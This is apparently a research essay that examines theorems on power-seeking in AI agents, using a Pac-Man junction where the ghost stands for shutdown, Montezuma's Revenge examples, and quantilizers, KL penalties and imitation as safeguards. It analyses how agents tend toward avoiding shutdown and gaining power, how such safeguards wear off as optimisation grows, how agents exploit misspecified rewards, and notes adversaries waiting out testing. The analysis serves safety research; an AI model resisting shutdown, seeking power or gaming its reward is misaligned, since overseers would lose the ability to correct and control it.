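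The satisficer's behaviour depends on its threshold t. If t is 0 or less, every outcome qualifies and all six utility functions favour the fruits. If t is above 5 but no higher than 10, only the best outcome qualifies and the satisficer behaves like a maximiser. If t is above 0 but no higher than 5, for instance t = 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 both qualify. The ghost is one of these two outcomes under four of the utility functions, which each produce an exact tie between the ghost and the fruits. The other two utility functions make the ghost worth 0 and favour the fruits.

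Turner and Tadepalli overlook these ties when they summarise their own figures. They tabulate a maximiser, a minimiser, a Boltzmann chooser with T = 1 and a satisficer with t = 3 under all six utility functions, and claim in the caption that each strictly prefers the larger set under two thirds of the functions. But the satisficer's entries show a strict preference under only two of the six, and ties under the other four. Turner repeats the claim in his thesis. The error doesn't affect the theorem, because ties count for neither side. However, it would be wrong to say that this satisficer prefers survival under most utility functions, because under most of them it is as likely to die as to live.

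Turner and Tadepalli also extend most of these results to cases where the utility function is uncertain. They rearrange a probability distribution over utility functions, rather than a single utility function, and compare average choice probabilities. Suppose a designer is certain to give the ghost 10 but tosses a coin to decide which fruit gets the 5. Rearranging this distribution gives only three distinct distributions: one where the ghost always gets the 10, one where the cherry does, and one where the apple does. A maximiser favours the fruits under two of the three. For quantilizers, they prove the result only for individual utility functions and conjecture that it extends to distributions.

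### The average is two thirds for all of them

Each row of probabilities in the table adds up to 1, apart from rounding. The reason is simple and leads to a stronger conclusion than the counts do.

Take any EU-determined rule that always chooses one of the three outcomes. Let w₁₀, w₅ and w₀ be the probabilities that it picks the outcome worth 10, the one worth 5 and the one worth 0. These are the same under all six utility functions, because the rule doesn't depend on labels, and they add up to 1. The ghost is worth 10 under two of the utility functions, 5 under two and 0 under two. Its average probability over the orbit is therefore

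(2w₁₀ + 2w₅ + 2w₀) / 6 = 1/3.

The fruits have the remaining average probability of 2/3. An agent that ignored its utilities and picked one of the three outcomes at random would also choose a fruit with probability 2/3. If m of the d certain outcomes belong to A, the same symmetry gives A an average probability of m/d.

The counts also follow, because at most one of w₁₀, w₅ and w₀ can exceed one half. If one does, the ghost wins under two utility functions and the fruits win under the other four. If none does, the ghost never wins, although there may be ties.

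I think the average is more informative than the ratio for understanding the theorem. Skill at maximising doesn't affect the average. The maximiser, the minimiser and the rule that always aims for the middle outcome all send Pac-Man to a fruit two thirds of the time on average, as does every Boltzmann chooser, whatever its temperature. Skill changes how the deaths are distributed among the utility functions. A maximiser always dies when the ghost is worth 10 and never otherwise, while a random chooser dies a third of the time under every utility function. By the counting measure, the random chooser even has the stronger tendency to survive, since it is more likely to pick a fruit than the ghost under all six utility functions.

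This holds for choosing an *outcome* at random, which differs from a program pressing buttons at random. With that restriction, the theorem does not support the idea that agents become more prone to seek power as they get better at maximising. If that idea is true, the reason must be something else, such as which outcomes an agent is able to bring about. The theorem also does not support the hope that we could make an agent safer by having it maximise less hard, because doing so does not change the orbit average within this class of rules. Turner concluded in 2021 that alignment is hard in the expected-utility framework because such procedures are so easy to redirect, not because they maximise too hard.

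A more recent model seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) blame optimisation pressure and recommend designs that limit it, such as quantilizers. In their model, researchers train an agent until its values are close to human values in some measurable sense, then let it optimise the world with power k. One of their examples of optimisation is Boltzmann choice with T = 1/k, except that the initial distribution need not be uniform. They prove that in a finite world where no state is perfect by human values, and not all states are equally good, a mistake about a single state can be enough for catastrophe, meaning that the expected value to humans falls to the lowest value of any state as k grows.

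Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Humans value the four results at 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. The agent's values are the same, except that it values the crash at 1. If it starts from a uniform distribution and uses Boltzmann choice with optimisation power k, the expected human value is 0.5 at k = 0, about 0.49 at k = 1, about 0.26 at k = 10 and less than 0.01 at k = 50. If the agent had the correct values, the expected human value at k = 10 would be about 0.87. Optimisation power therefore has a large effect in this example, and whether it helps or harms depends on the agent's values.

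These results are compatible with the constant average. The probability of a crash, averaged over all 24 rearrangements of the agent's four values, is one quarter at every k. Cross and colleagues hold the agent's values fixed and ask how more power changes the outcome. That question is more useful to a designer who has a particular utility function in mind, and limiting k can be good advice even though it doesn't change the average over the orbit. The orbit average would be the right guide only if we had no idea which outcomes the agent's utility function ranks highly.

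### Combining rules

Combining several rules does not remove the tendency. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to use Boltzmann choice with T = 1 or satisficing with t = 3. Its probability of going to the ghost is the average of the two entries in the table, which is about 0.75 if the ghost is worth 10, about 0.25 if it is worth 5 and almost 0 if it is worth 0. Four utility functions therefore favour the fruits and two favour the ghost, as before. An agent that tosses a coin between maximising and minimising goes to the ghost half the time when the ghost is worth 10 or 0, and never when it is worth 5. Two utility functions then favour the fruits, none favour the ghost and four are tied.

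This result is less obvious than it looks, because mixing decision rules doesn't in general preserve their orbit-level tendencies. For example, one rule might always pick the ghost when it is worth 10, and pick it 49% of the time otherwise. Another might always pick the ghost when it is worth 5, and pick it 49% of the time otherwise. Each rule favours the fruits by four utility functions to two. But a 50–50 mixture of the rules picks the ghost about 75% of the time under four utility functions, so it favours the ghost by four to two. Neither rule is EU-determined, since the ghost's three probabilities add up to 1.98 instead of 1. Mixing does preserve symmetry under relabelling, and the ratio follows from that symmetry.

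Turner and Tadepalli prove a lemma that covers more than mixtures. Suppose several scores are unchanged when we relabel options and utilities together, and each gives a set at least as high a score as any of its subsets. Then any combination of the scores that never decreases when one of them increases has the same two properties. For example, one could multiply the Boltzmann probability of a set by its satisficing probability, then add the probability that a maximiser would choose from it. The result isn't a probability, but the theorem's conclusion still applies to it.

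In 2021, Turner made the stronger claim that no combination of rules based on expected utility avoids the tendency. This is right if the combination is itself a way of choosing options and also depends only on expected utilities. For example, an agent might discard every option worth less than 3 and then apply Boltzmann choice to the rest, or maximise on some lists of expected utilities and minimise on others. The final choice probabilities of any such procedure are still a function of the unlabelled lists, so the main theorem applies as long as the involutions leave C unchanged.

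The claim is false without these two conditions. If we score each set by 1 minus the probability that a random chooser picks from it, the ghost gets 2/3 and the fruits get 1/3, so the ghost scores higher under every utility function. But this score is not the probability of choosing from the set, because adding an option to the set lowers the score.

The other failure is more relevant to real designs. Suppose an agent maximises when the ghost is worth 10, aims for the middle outcome when the ghost is worth 5, and minimises when the ghost is worth 0. Each of these three rules is EU-determined and, used alone, picks a fruit under four of the six utility functions. But the combined agent walks into the ghost under all six, because choosing between the rules requires knowing which outcome is the ghost, and a list of expected utilities doesn't contain that information.

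## Decision rules that favour particular options

The agent that walks into the ghost under all six utility functions is contrived, but ordinary decision rules also treat options unequally. An agent may examine some options before others, or it may have learned from people who nearly always did the same thing. If this makes it favour the ghost, giving the ghost's utility to the cherry does not make the agent as likely to choose the cherry as it was to choose the ghost. The proof for EU-determined rules relies on those two probabilities being equal.

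The counting theorem may still apply if the differences in utility are large enough to outweigh the bias. For three known rules, we can calculate when this happens at the junction. Turner and Tadepalli do not work out these cases, so we calculated the figures below from the rules' definitions.

### The order of search

The satisficer in Turner and Tadepalli looks at every option before it chooses. The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing in the 1950s, is usually read as describing a search that stops once it finds a good enough option. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) illustrates his idea with a person looking for an apartment, who stops at the first one that is good enough, so the result depends on the order in which the apartments come up.

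Suppose Pac-Man always considers the ghost first and takes the first outcome worth at least t. With t = 3, he accepts the ghost whenever it is worth 10 or 5, so he dies under four of the six utility functions, even if a fruit is worth more. With t = 7, he accepts the ghost only when it is worth 10, so he chooses a fruit under four of the six. If he considered the ghost last, he would never choose it at t = 3, because at least one fruit is always worth 5 or more. If he searched in a random order, each acceptable outcome would be equally likely to come up first, which gives the satisficer of the previous section.

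Adding more survival outcomes does not weaken this bias. If k of the d utilities are acceptable and the agent considers the ghost first, it takes the ghost in k/d of the rearrangements. With a thousand survival outcomes and 501 of the 1,001 utilities acceptable, the agent dies in just over half of the rearrangements, while a maximiser would die in one in 1,001.

Past behaviour can bias an agent in a similar way. Shinriki and colleagues study a rule for repeated choices between options whose payoffs the agent has to learn. The agent scores each option by subtracting an aspiration level (the payoff that counts as good enough) from the option's average payoff so far, then multiplying the difference by the option's share of past choices. It picks the option with the highest score. Suppose Pac-Man has replayed the junction many times, going to the ghost 90% of the time and to each fruit 5% of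 the time, and knows the payoffs. At an aspiration level of 3, a ghost worth 5 scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while a fruit worth 10 scores only 0.05 × 7 = 0.35, so he returns to the ghost. He would do so under four of the six utility functions at this aspiration level, but under two at a level of 7.

An aspiration level that no option can meet has the opposite effect. At a level of 12, every score is negative, and options that made up a small share of past choices have scores close to zero, so Pac-Man next chooses a fruit under all six utility functions. Shinriki and colleagues found that the agent never settles on one option when the level is unattainable.

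### A quantilizer with a lopsided base distribution

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximisers. Her paper's abstract, reprinted in MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. With a uniform base distribution, a quantilizer is an EU-determined rule, but the design is meant to use a base distribution that people have some reason to trust. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, takes this distribution from human demonstrations. At q = 1 the quantilizer then imitates the demonstrators, and as q approaches zero it picks the best-scoring action that any of them took.

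Quantilizers are appealing because they never make an option more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. Suppose the base probabilities are 0.9 for the ghost and 0.05 for each of the two fruits. The quantilizer then picks a fruit with probability at most 0.1/q. If q is above 0.2, this is less than one half, so the quantilizer is more likely to pick the ghost than a fruit under any utility function, including all six considered here.

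For smaller q, the result depends on how many fruits rank above the ghost. If the ghost is worth 0, both fruits rank above it and take up the first 0.1 of the top fraction. The ghost gets the remaining q − 0.1, which is less than half of q when q is below 0.2. If the ghost is worth 5, only one fruit ranks above it, and the ghost keeps its majority until q falls below 0.1. So the ghost wins under four utility functions when q is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the fruits win under four when q is below 0.1. The latter count is the same as for an unbiased maximiser, so the preference for the ghost no longer affects it.

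Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for uniform base distributions and conjecture (Conjecture B.13) that it also holds for others if the least likely option in B is at least as likely as the most likely option in A. The lopsided distribution fails this condition, since 0.05 is less than 0.9, so it is not a counterexample.

The conjecture is easy to verify when there is a single death outcome, every option is certain and no two utilities are equal. Any survival outcome that ranks above death enters the top fraction first and has at least as much base probability, so it ends up at least as likely as death. Death can therefore win only when it has the highest utility, which happens in one of every n + 1 rearrangements if there are n survival outcomes. If death does win there, its base probability exceeds q/2, as does that of every survival outcome, so survival wins all the other rearrangements.

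Requiring B to have more total base probability than A would not be enough. If the ghost has a base probability of 0.4 and each fruit has 0.3, the fruits lead by 0.6 to 0.4. But at q = 0.7, the ghost's probability is 0.4/0.7, or 57%, whether it is worth 10 or 5, so it is more likely than the two fruits together under four of the six utility functions. The fruits are more likely under all six at q = 1 and under four at q = 0.5, so in this example a moderate amount of optimisation favours the ghost.

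Carey studies how agents exploit a badly specified score, not power-seeking, but his results indicate how well the cap limits harm. He splits an agent's true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. Suppose the implicit reward is never positive, so that it consists only of hidden harm, and this harm averages at most k in the demonstrations. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. With q = 0.1, hidden harm that averages 1 among the demonstrators can average at most 10 for the quantilizer. If the implicit reward can be arbitrarily good or bad, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

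Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and move forward. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the score exploited it and did badly at the real aim, while quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task in which the guarantee applied. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

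*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to drawing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The draw is very likely safe, but the paper raises the practical problem of where such trusted distributions come from. It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer at scale. Carey approximated quantilizers by training networks to imitate only the best-scoring demonstrations, but a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, still describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

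### A penalty for leaving the base distribution

Another way to keep an agent close to trusted behaviour is to subtract a penalty from its reward. Let P be the base distribution and π the distribution of the agent's choices. The agent maximises

(average reward under π) − β × KL(π, P),

where KL(π, P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(x)/P(x)) over the agent's own choices x. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Developers often use a penalty of this kind when they fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, with the original model as P, though some recent recipes for training models to reason leave it out.

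The best choice of π has a simple formula:

π\*(x) = P(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward for option x and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute P(x) = Z × π\*(x) × e^(−r(x)/β) into the objective. The reward terms cancel and leave β ln Z − β × KL(π, π\*). The agent has no control over Z, so it does best by making the divergence zero, which means choosing π = π\*. If P is uniform, this is Boltzmann choice with temperature β. Cross and colleagues use the same formula in their model of optimisation power, with k in place of 1/β.

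The next case uses the lopsided base distribution again, with utilities as rewards and y = e^(5/β). When the ghost is worth 0, it wins if 0.9 > 0.05(y² + y), which holds for y below about 3.77, or β above 5/ln(3.77), which is also about 3.77. When the ghost is worth 5, it wins if 0.9y > 0.05(y² + 1), which holds for β above about 1.73. When it is worth 10, it always wins. So the ghost wins under all six utility functions for β above 3.77 and under four for β between 1.73 and 3.77, while the fruits win under four for β below 1.73.

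Multiplying by P(x) has the same effect as adding β ln P(x) to the reward of option x, so the penalised agent is a Boltzmann chooser with a bonus for options that are more likely under the base distribution. The ghost is 18 times as likely as either fruit, so its advantage is β ln 18, or about 2.9β. At β = 10 this is 29 units of utility, far more than the 10 units between the best outcome and the worst. At β = 1 it is 2.9 units, less than the gap between any two outcomes.

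### How the protection wears off

A preference for the ghost is a safeguard if the designers want the agent to accept shutdown. Raising the threshold t, lowering q or lowering β makes the agent optimise harder, and the safeguard fades. The table gives the probability of going to the ghost, as before, and its average over the orbit.

| Rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Average | Fruits / ghost |
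|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First acceptable, t = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 / 6 |
| First acceptable, t = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 2 / 4 |
| First acceptable, t = 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 4 / 2 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 / 6 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.15 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 2 / 4 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 4 / 2 |
| Penalty, β = 10 | 0.949 | 0.889 | 0.805 | 0.881 | 0 / 6 |
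| Penalty, β = 2.5 | 0.992 | 0.705 | 0.225 | 0.641 | 2 / 4 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | over 0.999 | 0.108 | 0.001 | 0.370 | 4 / 2 |

For EU-determined rules, the average is always one third, however hard the agent optimises. For rules that favour particular options, the average starts well above one third and falls towards it as the agent optimises harder. This gives some support to the intuition that optimising less hard is safer, but only if the agent has a safe preference that harder optimisation would override.

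When two utility functions favour the fruits and four favour the ghost, the counting theorem applies in reverse. The two that favour the fruits are those that make the ghost worth 0. Swapping the ghost's utility with either fruit's turns these two into four different functions that favour the ghost, so the procedure is 2-retargetable from survival to death.

When power-seeking is very rare in the base distribution, quantilizers and penalised agents stop protecting against it under different conditions. Suppose one survival outcome is worth 10, death is worth 0, and no other option matters. A quantilizer favours survival only if q is less than twice survival's base probability, so if survival becomes a thousand times rarer, q can be a thousand times smaller before the protection fails. A penalised agent favours survival if β is below 10/ln(R), where R is the base odds against survival. That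 threshold is 3.5 for odds of 18 to 1 and still 0.7 for odds of a million to one. If survival were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the penalised agent's threshold would be a hundred times higher, but the quantilizer's would stay the same because it uses only the ranking of outcomes. A penalty therefore protects poorly against an outcome with an enormous reward. Neither agent ever chooses an option with a base probability of exactly zero, so excluding an option completely works however small q or β is and however large the reward.

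A test at low optimisation pressure can miss the change. At q = 0.5, our quantilizer prefers the ghost under every utility function, and its choices give no sign that most of these preferences will reverse at q = 0.05. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what we care about once we select for it. It distinguishes four versions of the law, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. The last involves adversaries, who have reason to wait until testing is over.

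Keeping the pressure low reduces performance. If the ghost is worth 0, any rule that still favours it picks a fruit less than half the time, so its expected utility is below 5, when 10 is available. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation as a safety measure for a similar reason. Weaker optimisation restricts an agent's planning and execution in general, and the safety benefit is unlikely to justify the lost performance.

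*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is more favourable to a narrower restriction, which is to train agents only on results within a limited time horizon. An agent then has no training incentive to develop elaborate long-term plans, but its performance on short tasks need not suffer. Swapping the rewards of two outcomes beyond the horizon cannot change what the agent learns, so those rewards can't retarget it from one outcome to the other.

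### Imitation learning

In 2021, Turner's example of a biased procedure was imitation learning, in which a program learns to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. In the table's terms, it is a quantilizer with q = 1, or a penalised agent with an infinite β. It has no utility function, so nobody can redirect it by changing one. Turner also thought it much less likely to encourage catastrophic behaviour, because it stays close to the demonstrations, and few of these include the strange situations that an agent needs a lot of power to reach.

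This is a good reason to expect imitators to be safer than maximisers, but they do not escape the counting theorem in general. The theorem allows any parameter we can rearrange, and an imitator's parameter is its demonstrations. If 90% of them end at the ghost and 5% at each fruit, rearranging the three frequencies gives three data sets. The imitator usually survives under two of them, so it is 2-retargetable, like a maximiser. We are protected because the demonstrations come from actual people, so we have no reason to treat the rearranged data sets as equally likely.

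An imitator's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the demonstrations. People look both ways before crossing a road and save money, and a program that copies them will do some of the same things. This is a mild kind of power-seeking that comes from the data and doesn't depend on the number of available outcomes. If the base distribution at the junction favoured the fruits as strongly as ours favours the ghost, the imitator would stay alive almost every time.

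The other drawback is that an imitator is limited by its demonstrators. For example, Turner notes that it can be hard to get even a perfect imitator to do a backflip if you can't do one yourself. When the ghost is worth 0, an imitator of our lopsided distribution gets an expected utility of only 0.75. A designer who wants more has to add some selection for good results by lowering q or β, which gives up part of the protection.

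### Turner's other ways out

Besides biasing the procedure, Turner listed other ways to avoid power-seeking. One is to know enough about the objective in advance to rule out most of its rearrangements. If a designer is certain to give the ghost the highest utility, only two of the six utility functions remain, and a maximiser dies under both. In Turner's deliberately artificial example, a green pixel appears whenever the agent has sought power, and we know that the utility function returns zero whenever the pixel appears. This works only if some outcome without the pixel has positive utility. If all such outcomes had negative utility, the agent would prefer to seek power. Turner considered the approach risky because much of the difficulty of alignment comes from not knowing what a given objective will lead to.

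The research programme *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* avoids utility functions altogether, on the grounds that there may be no objective function that would make a very capable AI behave morally. Its agents fall outside the theorem about EU-determined rules, but they still need some input that specifies what they should achieve. If rearranging that input can redirect an agent from a small set of outcomes to a larger one, the general counting theorem applies, as it does to the chooser whose only parameter is a number from 1 to 6. The designers would have to show that something other than the missing utility function makes their agents treat safe and unsafe outcomes differently.

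Turner was less hopeful about avoiding power-seeking through technicalities, such as an environment that lacks the exact symmetries the proofs need, or one that is infinite or only partially observable. He doubted that adding irregular randomness to the environment would stop agents from trying to stay alive, and he saw no reason why partially observable environments would be any safer.

The most drastic option is microscope AI, a proposal to train a model but never let it act. Researchers would study what the model has learned about the world and use that knowledge themselves. The theorem would not apply, because the model would choose no outcomes. But people would have to do all the planning and work, and they could use only what they managed to extract and understand.

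Turner conceded that these ways of avoiding the tendency have drawbacks. He was not sure that we should want to avoid it entirely, since we probably want capable agents that gain power on our behalf. He hoped for an AI that could take decisive action to end the period of danger from AI, which a close imitator of ordinary human behaviour could hardly do. A procedure that people can easily redirect is also useful for more tasks and therefore worth more money. But it should fail gracefully when someone gives it a slightly wrong objective. Turner called the conflict between these two demands a key tension but offered no way to resolve it.

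## What is being chosen, and how options are counted

So far, we have described Pac-Man as choosing between a ghost, a cherry and an apple. We could equally describe him as choosing between left and right, thousands of sequences of joystick movements, or final screens that differ by a few pixels. Each description gives a different set of options to count, and changing the description can reverse the counting theorem's prediction.

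### Five actions, one of them safe

Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. The player starts on a platform in the first room and can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Moving down leads to a ladder. Let A contain only "down" and let B contain the other four actions. Suppose an agent picks whichever first action has the highest reward, and the reward depends only on the action, not on what happens afterwards. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the five actions. "Down" gets the highest reward in 24 of them and an action in B gets it in the other 96, so the agent chooses from B under four times as many assignments as it chooses "down".

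Turner and Tadepalli then imagine that the player will die unless the first action is "down". The same four-to-one ratio now favours dying. But suppose the agent cares about how the game ends rather than which action it takes first. If going down can lead to 1,000 different endings, and each of the other four actions leads to a different kind of death, a maximiser that assigns a different utility to every ending tends to choose "down", by 250 to one.

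Both results are correct because they rearrange different parameters. The first swaps the rewards of two actions, and the second swaps the utilities of two endings. An agent that cares only about endings has no reward for moving left, so nobody can redirect it by changing that reward.

Turner and Tadepalli consider redirecting a decision-maker toward different actions less concerning than redirecting it toward different final outcomes, but also less useful in practice. This seems right, since someone who trains a cleaning robot wants a clean room and rarely cares which wheel turns first.

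### Random movements and random destinations

An agent that chooses at random also behaves very differently at the two levels. Turner and Tadepalli compare turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination. The random choosers in the earlier tables are of the second kind, since they pick an outcome at random and then reliably bring it about.

Suppose an agent can survive the first room only by taking one particular sequence of ten actions, and 990 of the 1,000 possible endings come after that sequence. An agent that picks one of the five actions at random at every step completes the sequence about once in 9.8 million attempts, while an agent that picks an ending at random, and knows how to reach it, survives 99% of the time.

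In Turner's view, random movement fails for the same reason that instrumental convergence occurs. If most goals require the same few preparatory steps, those steps form a bottleneck, and an agent that moves at random will rarely get through it.

The distinction also affects best-of-k sampling. Suppose an agent draws 1,000 random action sequences and carries out the best one. It treats all sequences alike, so it follows an EU-determined rule for choosing *sequences*. But only about one in 9,800 such samples contains the one sequence that leads to survival, so the agent almost always dies, whatever utilities it assigns to the endings. As a rule for choosing *endings*, this procedure has a base distribution that gives nearly all the probability to death.

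### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli also ask whether an agent would leave the first room. In their simplest version, the agent plays for 1,000 steps, and a reward function assigns a number to each possible final screen. Only the final screen counts. The game is deterministic, so a perfect player can end on any reachable screen it chooses.

Some final screens can appear only if the agent has left the first room. Call these *leave screens*, and call all the other reachable ones *stay screens*. A maximiser that breaks ties at random then favours leave screens by n to one, where

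n = (number of leave screens) / (number of stay screens), rounded down.

Since the player can reach each screen with certainty, n is the number of copies of the smaller set that the larger one contains. Turner and Tadepalli do not give the actual numbers, but they expect n to be large because an agent that leaves can reach more rooms, scores and combinations of items.

This result is about screens, but the original question was about what the agent does. The final screen may not show whether the agent left the first room, because the agent can leave and return. If the final screen shows the player in the first room next to an open door, the agent may have gone through and come back, or it may have only opened the door. This counts as a stay screen even if the agent left, because the agent could have reached the same screen without leaving.

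Lemma C.5 deals with this problem through two inequalities:

P(the agent never left) ≤ P(stay screen)

P(leave screen) ≤ P(the agent left)

An agent that never left must end on a stay screen, because it cannot reach any of the others. An agent that ends on a leave screen must have left. So if a reward function makes leave screens more likely than stay screens, then

P(left) ≥ P(leave screen) > P(stay screen) ≥ P(never left).

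Every reward function that favoured leave screens therefore also favours leaving, and any that favours never leaving must have favoured stay screens. Moving from screens to behaviour can only add reward functions to the larger group and remove them from the smaller one, so the ratio of n to one still holds. We cannot infer from this result where the agent ends up, since an agent that leaves and returns still counts as having left.

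### Rewards for keys, swords, torches and amulets

A typical reward function that assigns a separate number to every screen would look like random noise to a person. Designers usually write something much shorter. In Turner and Tadepalli's second version, the reward depends only on the items that the player holds at the end:

reward = a × keys + b × swords + c × torches + d × amulets.

The parameter now consists of the four weights a, b, c and d. If the agent stays in the first room, it can finish with one key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can finish with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet or nothing, among other possibilities. Swapping "key" and "sword" turns the set {key, nothing} into {sword, nothing}. Swapping "key" with "torch" or with "amulet" gives two more copies. Turner and Tadepalli use these three swaps in Proposition C.9 to conclude that the weight settings that make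 a maximiser leave the room outnumber those that make it stay by at least three to one.

The ratio is easy to verify if the agent can take only one item and the weights are all positive and different. The four weights can be assigned to the items in 24 ways. The key has the highest weight in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent has to leave to get the item it values most.

But the agent can take more than one item. Turner and Tadepalli mention that an agent that explores three more rooms can finish with both a sword and a key. If the key is worth 2 and the sword 1, the key alone gives a reward of 2 and the two together give 3. The two together are worth more than the key alone for any positive weights, so a true maximiser leaves the room under all 24 arrangements. A ratio of three to one is then correct but far too weak, and there is nothing to retarget, because the agent never stays.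 Turner and Tadepalli argue in their main text that an agent that stays must value the key above the sword, so swapping the two weights sends it after the sword. This argument only makes sense for a weaker agent, such as one that can fetch either item but not both.

The proof of Proposition C.9 also covers less than the proposition claims, because its last line restricts the result to strictly positive weights, while the proposition allows any weights, including negative ones. I think the broader claim is still true, provided that the agent can hold a key together with any one of the other items. A maximiser can then favour staying in the room only if the key has a positive weight and the other three items have negative weights, for example 3 for the key and −1, −2 and −4 for the others. If any other item had a positive weight, the agent would score higher by holding that item too. If no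 item has a positive weight, finishing with nothing is optimal, and most of the screens with an empty inventory are outside the room.

Swapping the key's weight with another item's makes that item the only one with a positive weight, so the agent has to leave to get it. The three swaps always produce different weights because each makes a different item valuable. At least 18 of the 24 arrangements therefore favour leaving. The three-to-one ratio is informative for weights of this kind, which the printed proof leaves out.

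The room and the agent's skill are the same, but the ratio is much smaller here than for arbitrary rewards over screens because four weights can express far fewer goals than a separate number for every screen. The very large n matters only if we count all the noise-like reward functions as possible inputs.

### How many ways are there to die?

To count outcomes, we must also decide which differences between them matter. So far we have treated death at Pac-Man's junction as a single outcome. Suppose instead that the final screen depends on how the ghost catches him, and that he can choose between these deaths. The table gives the ratio that the counting theorem guarantees for EU-determined rules, and the average probability of death over an orbit, which is the number of death screens divided by the total number of screens.

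| Death screens | Fruit screens | Guaranteed ratio | Average probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 to 1 for survival | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 to 1 for death | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 for death | 83% |

Nothing about the ghost or the fruit has changed, but with ten death screens most utility functions lead Pac-Man to his death.

It matters that he can choose how he dies. Suppose that going left instead produces one of the ten death screens at random. If the twelve screens have the utilities 1 to 12 in some order, a maximiser goes left only when the average of the ten death utilities exceeds the higher of the two fruit utilities. Of the 66 pairs of utilities that the fruits might have, the maximiser dies for 15, survives for 50 and is indifferent for one. Extra death screens therefore don't make death much more attractive unless the agent can choose among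 them.

Allowing only utility functions that value all ten deaths equally does not restore the original two-to-one ratio if we still rearrange all twelve numbers. Suppose every death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Only two arrangements of these numbers value all deaths equally, this one and the one that swaps the values of the two fruits, and a maximiser dies under both. To restore the ratio, we have to treat "death" as a single label and rearrange three numbers. So we have to decide what counts as one outcome before we apply the theorem.

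In *MDPs are not subjective*, where MDP stands for Markov decision process, Turner discusses the objection that what looks like one state to us might really be a million different states, in which case optimal policies would tend to go there. He once accepted this objection but later rejected it. He argues that we are not free to describe the environment however we like, because the agent's implementation and the dynamics of the task determine the model. For example, if Pac-Man's program receives the whole screen as input, the number of different death screens it can receive is a fact about the game.

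A reader replied that the choice of architecture is then the subjective part, since people decide what the agent's states and actions are. Turner answered that this choice is an empirical matter and that the model does not have to be unique. His prediction is about the agents people actually build.

This is a good answer to the objection that anyone can get any prediction by redescribing the same agent, but it does not make the ratio a reliable guide to danger. If a programmer adds a clock to the game-over screen, and Pac-Man can choose when to die, he can reach more distinct game-over screens. An agent with a typical utility function over screens would now care about the clock, but an agent whose designer only wanted it to eat fruit would not.

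Thorstad turns this into a dilemma with Dreamland, his network of harmless states that replaces shutdown. If most agents would enter Dreamland, we could easily make them harmless by offering them one. If they would instead recognise that its states are nearly the same and value them about equally, we can't predict much about what they will do from the number of states. But then we also can't conclude much from ordinary shutdown being only one state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer.

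I also find the second answer more plausible, and it applies to survival as much as to death. Many of the leave screens in Montezuma's Revenge differ only in the score or in the player's exact position. If a goal ignores these differences, they should not increase n. We need the number of differences that the agent's possible goals could depend on, and we cannot find it from the environment alone.

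### An environment that records every action

A more general version of the objection applies to every environment. We can rewrite any environment so that each state includes a complete log of the actions taken so far. No two histories then lead to the same state, and the possible futures form a tree. If every state offers the same number of actions, every state has an identical tree of futures below it. If we also draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, all states have equal power in Turner and colleagues' sense.

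After the agent dies, its actions no longer affect the game, but each one still leads to a new state because the log records it. Counting endings therefore becomes counting actions again. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, every first action except "down" is fatal. An agent with five actions can produce about 9.8 million different logs in ten steps, and four fifths of them begin with a fatal action. If a maximiser assigns an independent utility to every log, the odds are therefore at least four to one that it dies.

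The reader who raised this objection found it absurd that adding a small log, which affects nothing else, could make instrumental convergence disappear. Turner agreed that it disappears for most reward functions over the logged states, but almost all of these depend on the log. The reward functions of the original environment ignore the log and still lead to the same behaviour as before. They are a small, highly structured subset of the reward functions of the rewritten environment. Turner argued that the goals we would want to give an AI are also structured, so we should still expect instrumental convergence in practice.

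He also argued that the log is unrealistic because it keeps recording the agent's choices after the agent has been destroyed. The reader had suggested a security camera as a realistic equivalent, but a dead agent cannot affect what a camera records. The reader replied with the example of a robot locked in a box, which can still move but cannot influence anything outside. More generally, the objection requires only that the agent's past actions can be worked out from every later state. The reader thought this plausible for complex environments, since in a deterministic world that could also run backwards, the present usually contains enough information to reconstruct the past.

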